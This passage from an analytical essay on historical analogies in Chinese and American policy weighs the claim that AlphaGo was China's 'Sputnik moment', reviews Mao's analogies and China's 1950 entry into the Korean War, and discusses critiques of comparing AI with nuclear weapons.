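Most of Allison's cases predate nuclear weapons and historians dispute several of them, so his count does not mean that war is 75 per cent likely. The Toda Peace Institute's *China–US Relations After Trump’s Beijing Visit* rejects the deterministic reading and describes a managed rivalry in which each side constrains the other. In China, Wang's *Responding to the “Three Questions of the Era”* (2026) answered Xi's question with a “new type of major-country relations”, a phrase Xi had promoted since his first years in office.

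### Was AlphaGo China's Sputnik?

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, and that July the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In many Western accounts, the shock of these defeats led to the plan.

The description of AlphaGo as China's "Sputnik moment" is at least a year older than *AI Superpowers* (2018), by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who usually gets the credit for it. Lee says in the book that more than 280 million people in China watched the 2016 match and that the country caught AI fever overnight. The *New York Times* report reprinted in AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* attributes the phrase to two professors who had advised the government. Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI* repeated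 their account that month without naming them, and CNAS's *China and the US are battling* carried an article on 3 August 2017 calling AlphaGo a second Sputnik.

Later writers added to the story. A Belfer Center paper, citing Lee's book, begins with Xi's personal reaction to the Go champion's defeat. Much of the published support for the claim therefore traces back to two anonymous advisers and to Lee, who ran a fund that invested in Chinese technology companies and stood to benefit from the excitement.

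The planning had started earlier. Wu Fei (2019), a computer scientist at Pan's university, gave the dates in a presentation:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | Pan and two other senior engineers discuss "AI 2.0" |
| 21 December 2015 | The Chinese Academy of Engineering approves Pan's study |
| *9–15 March 2016* | *AlphaGo plays Lee Sedol* |
| 22 March 2016 | The study holds its launch meeting |
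| May 2016 | The team proposes a national AI programme to the leadership |
| July 2016 | The team hears the leadership's response |
| *May 2017* | *AlphaGo plays Ke Jie* |
| July 2017 | The government publishes its plan |

The academy approved the study eleven weeks before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, so the match can't have caused it, though it may have sped things up. At the launch meeting, a week after the last game, officials urged the team to "lay eggs along the way", meaning to produce useful results before the study ended, and the team decided to propose a full national programme. Pan's article from that year mentions the match as one breakthrough among several and gives more space to the spread of the internet, sensors and large datasets. Pan and Wu had some reason to stress their own foresight, but the approval date does not depend on their memories.

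Ding reports the two professors' remark and also calls it a myth that planning began in 2017. He adds that Chinese officials followed American AI strategy closely, and the White House published its own AI research plan in October 2016. China would probably still have had a national AI plan without AlphaGo, though perhaps a later or smaller one.

The comparison with Sputnik is therefore better than its users realise. American supporters of federal aid to education also had a proposal before the satellite went up in 1957, and they used the shock to get it through. But AlphaGo belonged to a company rather than a hostile government, and it threatened nobody. Chinese authorities also blocked live video of the Ke Jie match at the last minute, which is hard to reconcile with a leadership using the match to rouse the public.

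### Closed archives and scripted speeches

Historians can check Lyndon Johnson's speeches on Vietnam against recordings of his telephone calls, but nobody outside the party can check Xi's speeches against his private conversations. Aides draft his speeches, state media summarise the Politburo's meetings, and other leaders repeat his phrases. A historical comparison that appears in a hundred speeches may reflect the leadership's thinking, or one editor's instruction. China's foreign ministry opened part of its archive in 2004 but withdrew most of the files about a decade later.

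*Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018) comes a little closer to the decisions. It is a lecture on AI to the standing committee of the national legislature, and it records what an expert told officials, though not what they made of it. The comparisons also vary with the audience. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi opened *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where American researchers launched the field. That history suits a call for cooperation, much as the two bombs suit a call for self-reliance in Wuhan.

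Zhang Qingmin and Pan Lijun (2010) made the fullest count of a Chinese leader's analogies in a study of Mao's foreign policy. They examined 139 texts from 1949 onwards in an official collection and found 14 kinds of modern historical analogy. The analogies, which Mao used nearly 30 times, were mostly about war, revolution and resistance to imperialism.

In June 1949, Mao explained why the new state would "lean to one side", towards Moscow. He said that Sun Yat-sen, the revolutionary who helped overthrow the Qing, had appealed to the capitalist countries many times and received nothing, and that only the Soviet Union had helped him. Mao also reasoned that the First World War had produced one socialist state of 200 million people and the Second had produced a socialist camp of 900 million, so a third world war would finish imperialism. He opposed such a war but said he did not fear it.

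Zhang and Pan conclude that Mao used analogies both to reach policies and to explain them. The claim that he used them to explain policies is well supported. To show that he also used them to reach policies, Zhang and Pan rely partly on Khong's argument that a leader who repeats an analogy for years probably believes it. That argument is no stronger for Mao than it was for Johnson's advisers. Party and foreign ministry editors chose the texts, many of which record Mao trying to persuade foreign visitors. Zhang and Pan also suggest that Mao leaned to the Soviet side because he feared being isolated like Tito, the Yugoslav leader whom Moscow had cast out in 1948. They acknowledge that Mao did not say so at the time.

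### October 1950

China's entry into the Korean War is much better documented, because Russia opened Soviet files in the 1990s and Chinese editors had already published some of Mao's telegrams. The two sets do not always agree. In a telegram to Stalin dated 2 October 1950, published in a Chinese collection in 1987, Mao said that China had decided to send troops. In the message found in the Soviet files, he warned that sending troops now could have very serious consequences and said that many comrades urged caution. Most historians think Mao drafted the Chinese version but held it back when his colleagues objected.

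Most of the leaders who met on 4 and 5 October listed reasons to stay out. China had barely finished its civil war, and the Americans had better weapons and the atomic bomb. General Peng Dehuai, who took command, later recalled deciding that the United States was like a tiger, which eats people when it is hungry whether or not they provoke it. The image was a favourite of Mao's, and the historian Yang Kuisong (2007) calls this lesson the most important thing Mao had learned from the revolution. In later work, Yang traces how such lessons from class struggle carried over into foreign policy.

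Stalin then said that Soviet aircraft would not be ready to protect Chinese troops for at least two months. Mao halted the preparations on 12 October, but the Politburo met again the next day and decided to go ahead. Mao gave practical reasons for the decision in a telegram. He wrote that American troops on the Yalu river would tie down China's north-eastern army and threaten the region's electricity supply, and that enemies at home and abroad would grow bolder. The Chinese troops crossed the river on 19 October.

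Zhou Enlai drew the clearest historical analogy five days later, when he said that the Americans were following Japan's old road through Korea to Manchuria and from there to the rest of China. He was explaining a decision already made. He may well have believed it earlier, since he had lived through the Japanese conquest, but geography, the revolution's security and relations with Stalin are more prominent in the surviving record of the deliberations. Historians still disagree about which motive mattered most. Chen Jian stresses Mao's revolutionary ambitions, while Shen Zhihua stresses his need to win Stalin's trust. Mao later said that Stalin stopped suspecting him of being another Tito only after China had fought in Korea.

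### Habits in common

Truman flew back to Washington in June 1950 thinking about Japan's seizure of Manchuria. Four months later, Zhou Enlai spoke to his colleagues about the same conquest and compared the Americans to the Japanese. Each side saw the other as repeating the aggression of the 1930s, and each overreached after its first success. Truman sent his army north towards the Yalu. That winter Mao ordered his tired troops south across the 38th parallel, against Peng Dehuai's advice, and by the following summer they had been pushed back near the parallel.

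Leaders in both countries have also invoked Munich. In September 1939, and again in 1941, Mao warned of a "Far Eastern Munich" in which the Western powers would buy off Japan at China's expense. In May 1974, speaking to Edward Heath, who had been Eden's chief whip during Suez, he compared Western attitudes to the Soviet Union with those of Chamberlain and Daladier. Zhang and Pan find that Mao, like the Western leaders Khong and May studied, preferred analogies to recent events he had lived through.

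People in both countries also see the other side's analogies more clearly than their own. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, make a good case against comparing AI with nuclear technology. They object that the comparison rests on how exceptional each technology is for its time rather than on how the two work. Regulators of nuclear material know what the danger is but not who has it, while nobody can say in advance what all the dangers of AI are. Su and Jia also object that the Cold War comparison leaves out other countries.

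They illustrate the use of analogies as justification with American hawks who invoke the Cold War to mobilise support against China. They do not ask whether Chinese officials use "two bombs, one satellite" in the same way, though that comparison also takes a nuclear weapons programme as the model for AI.
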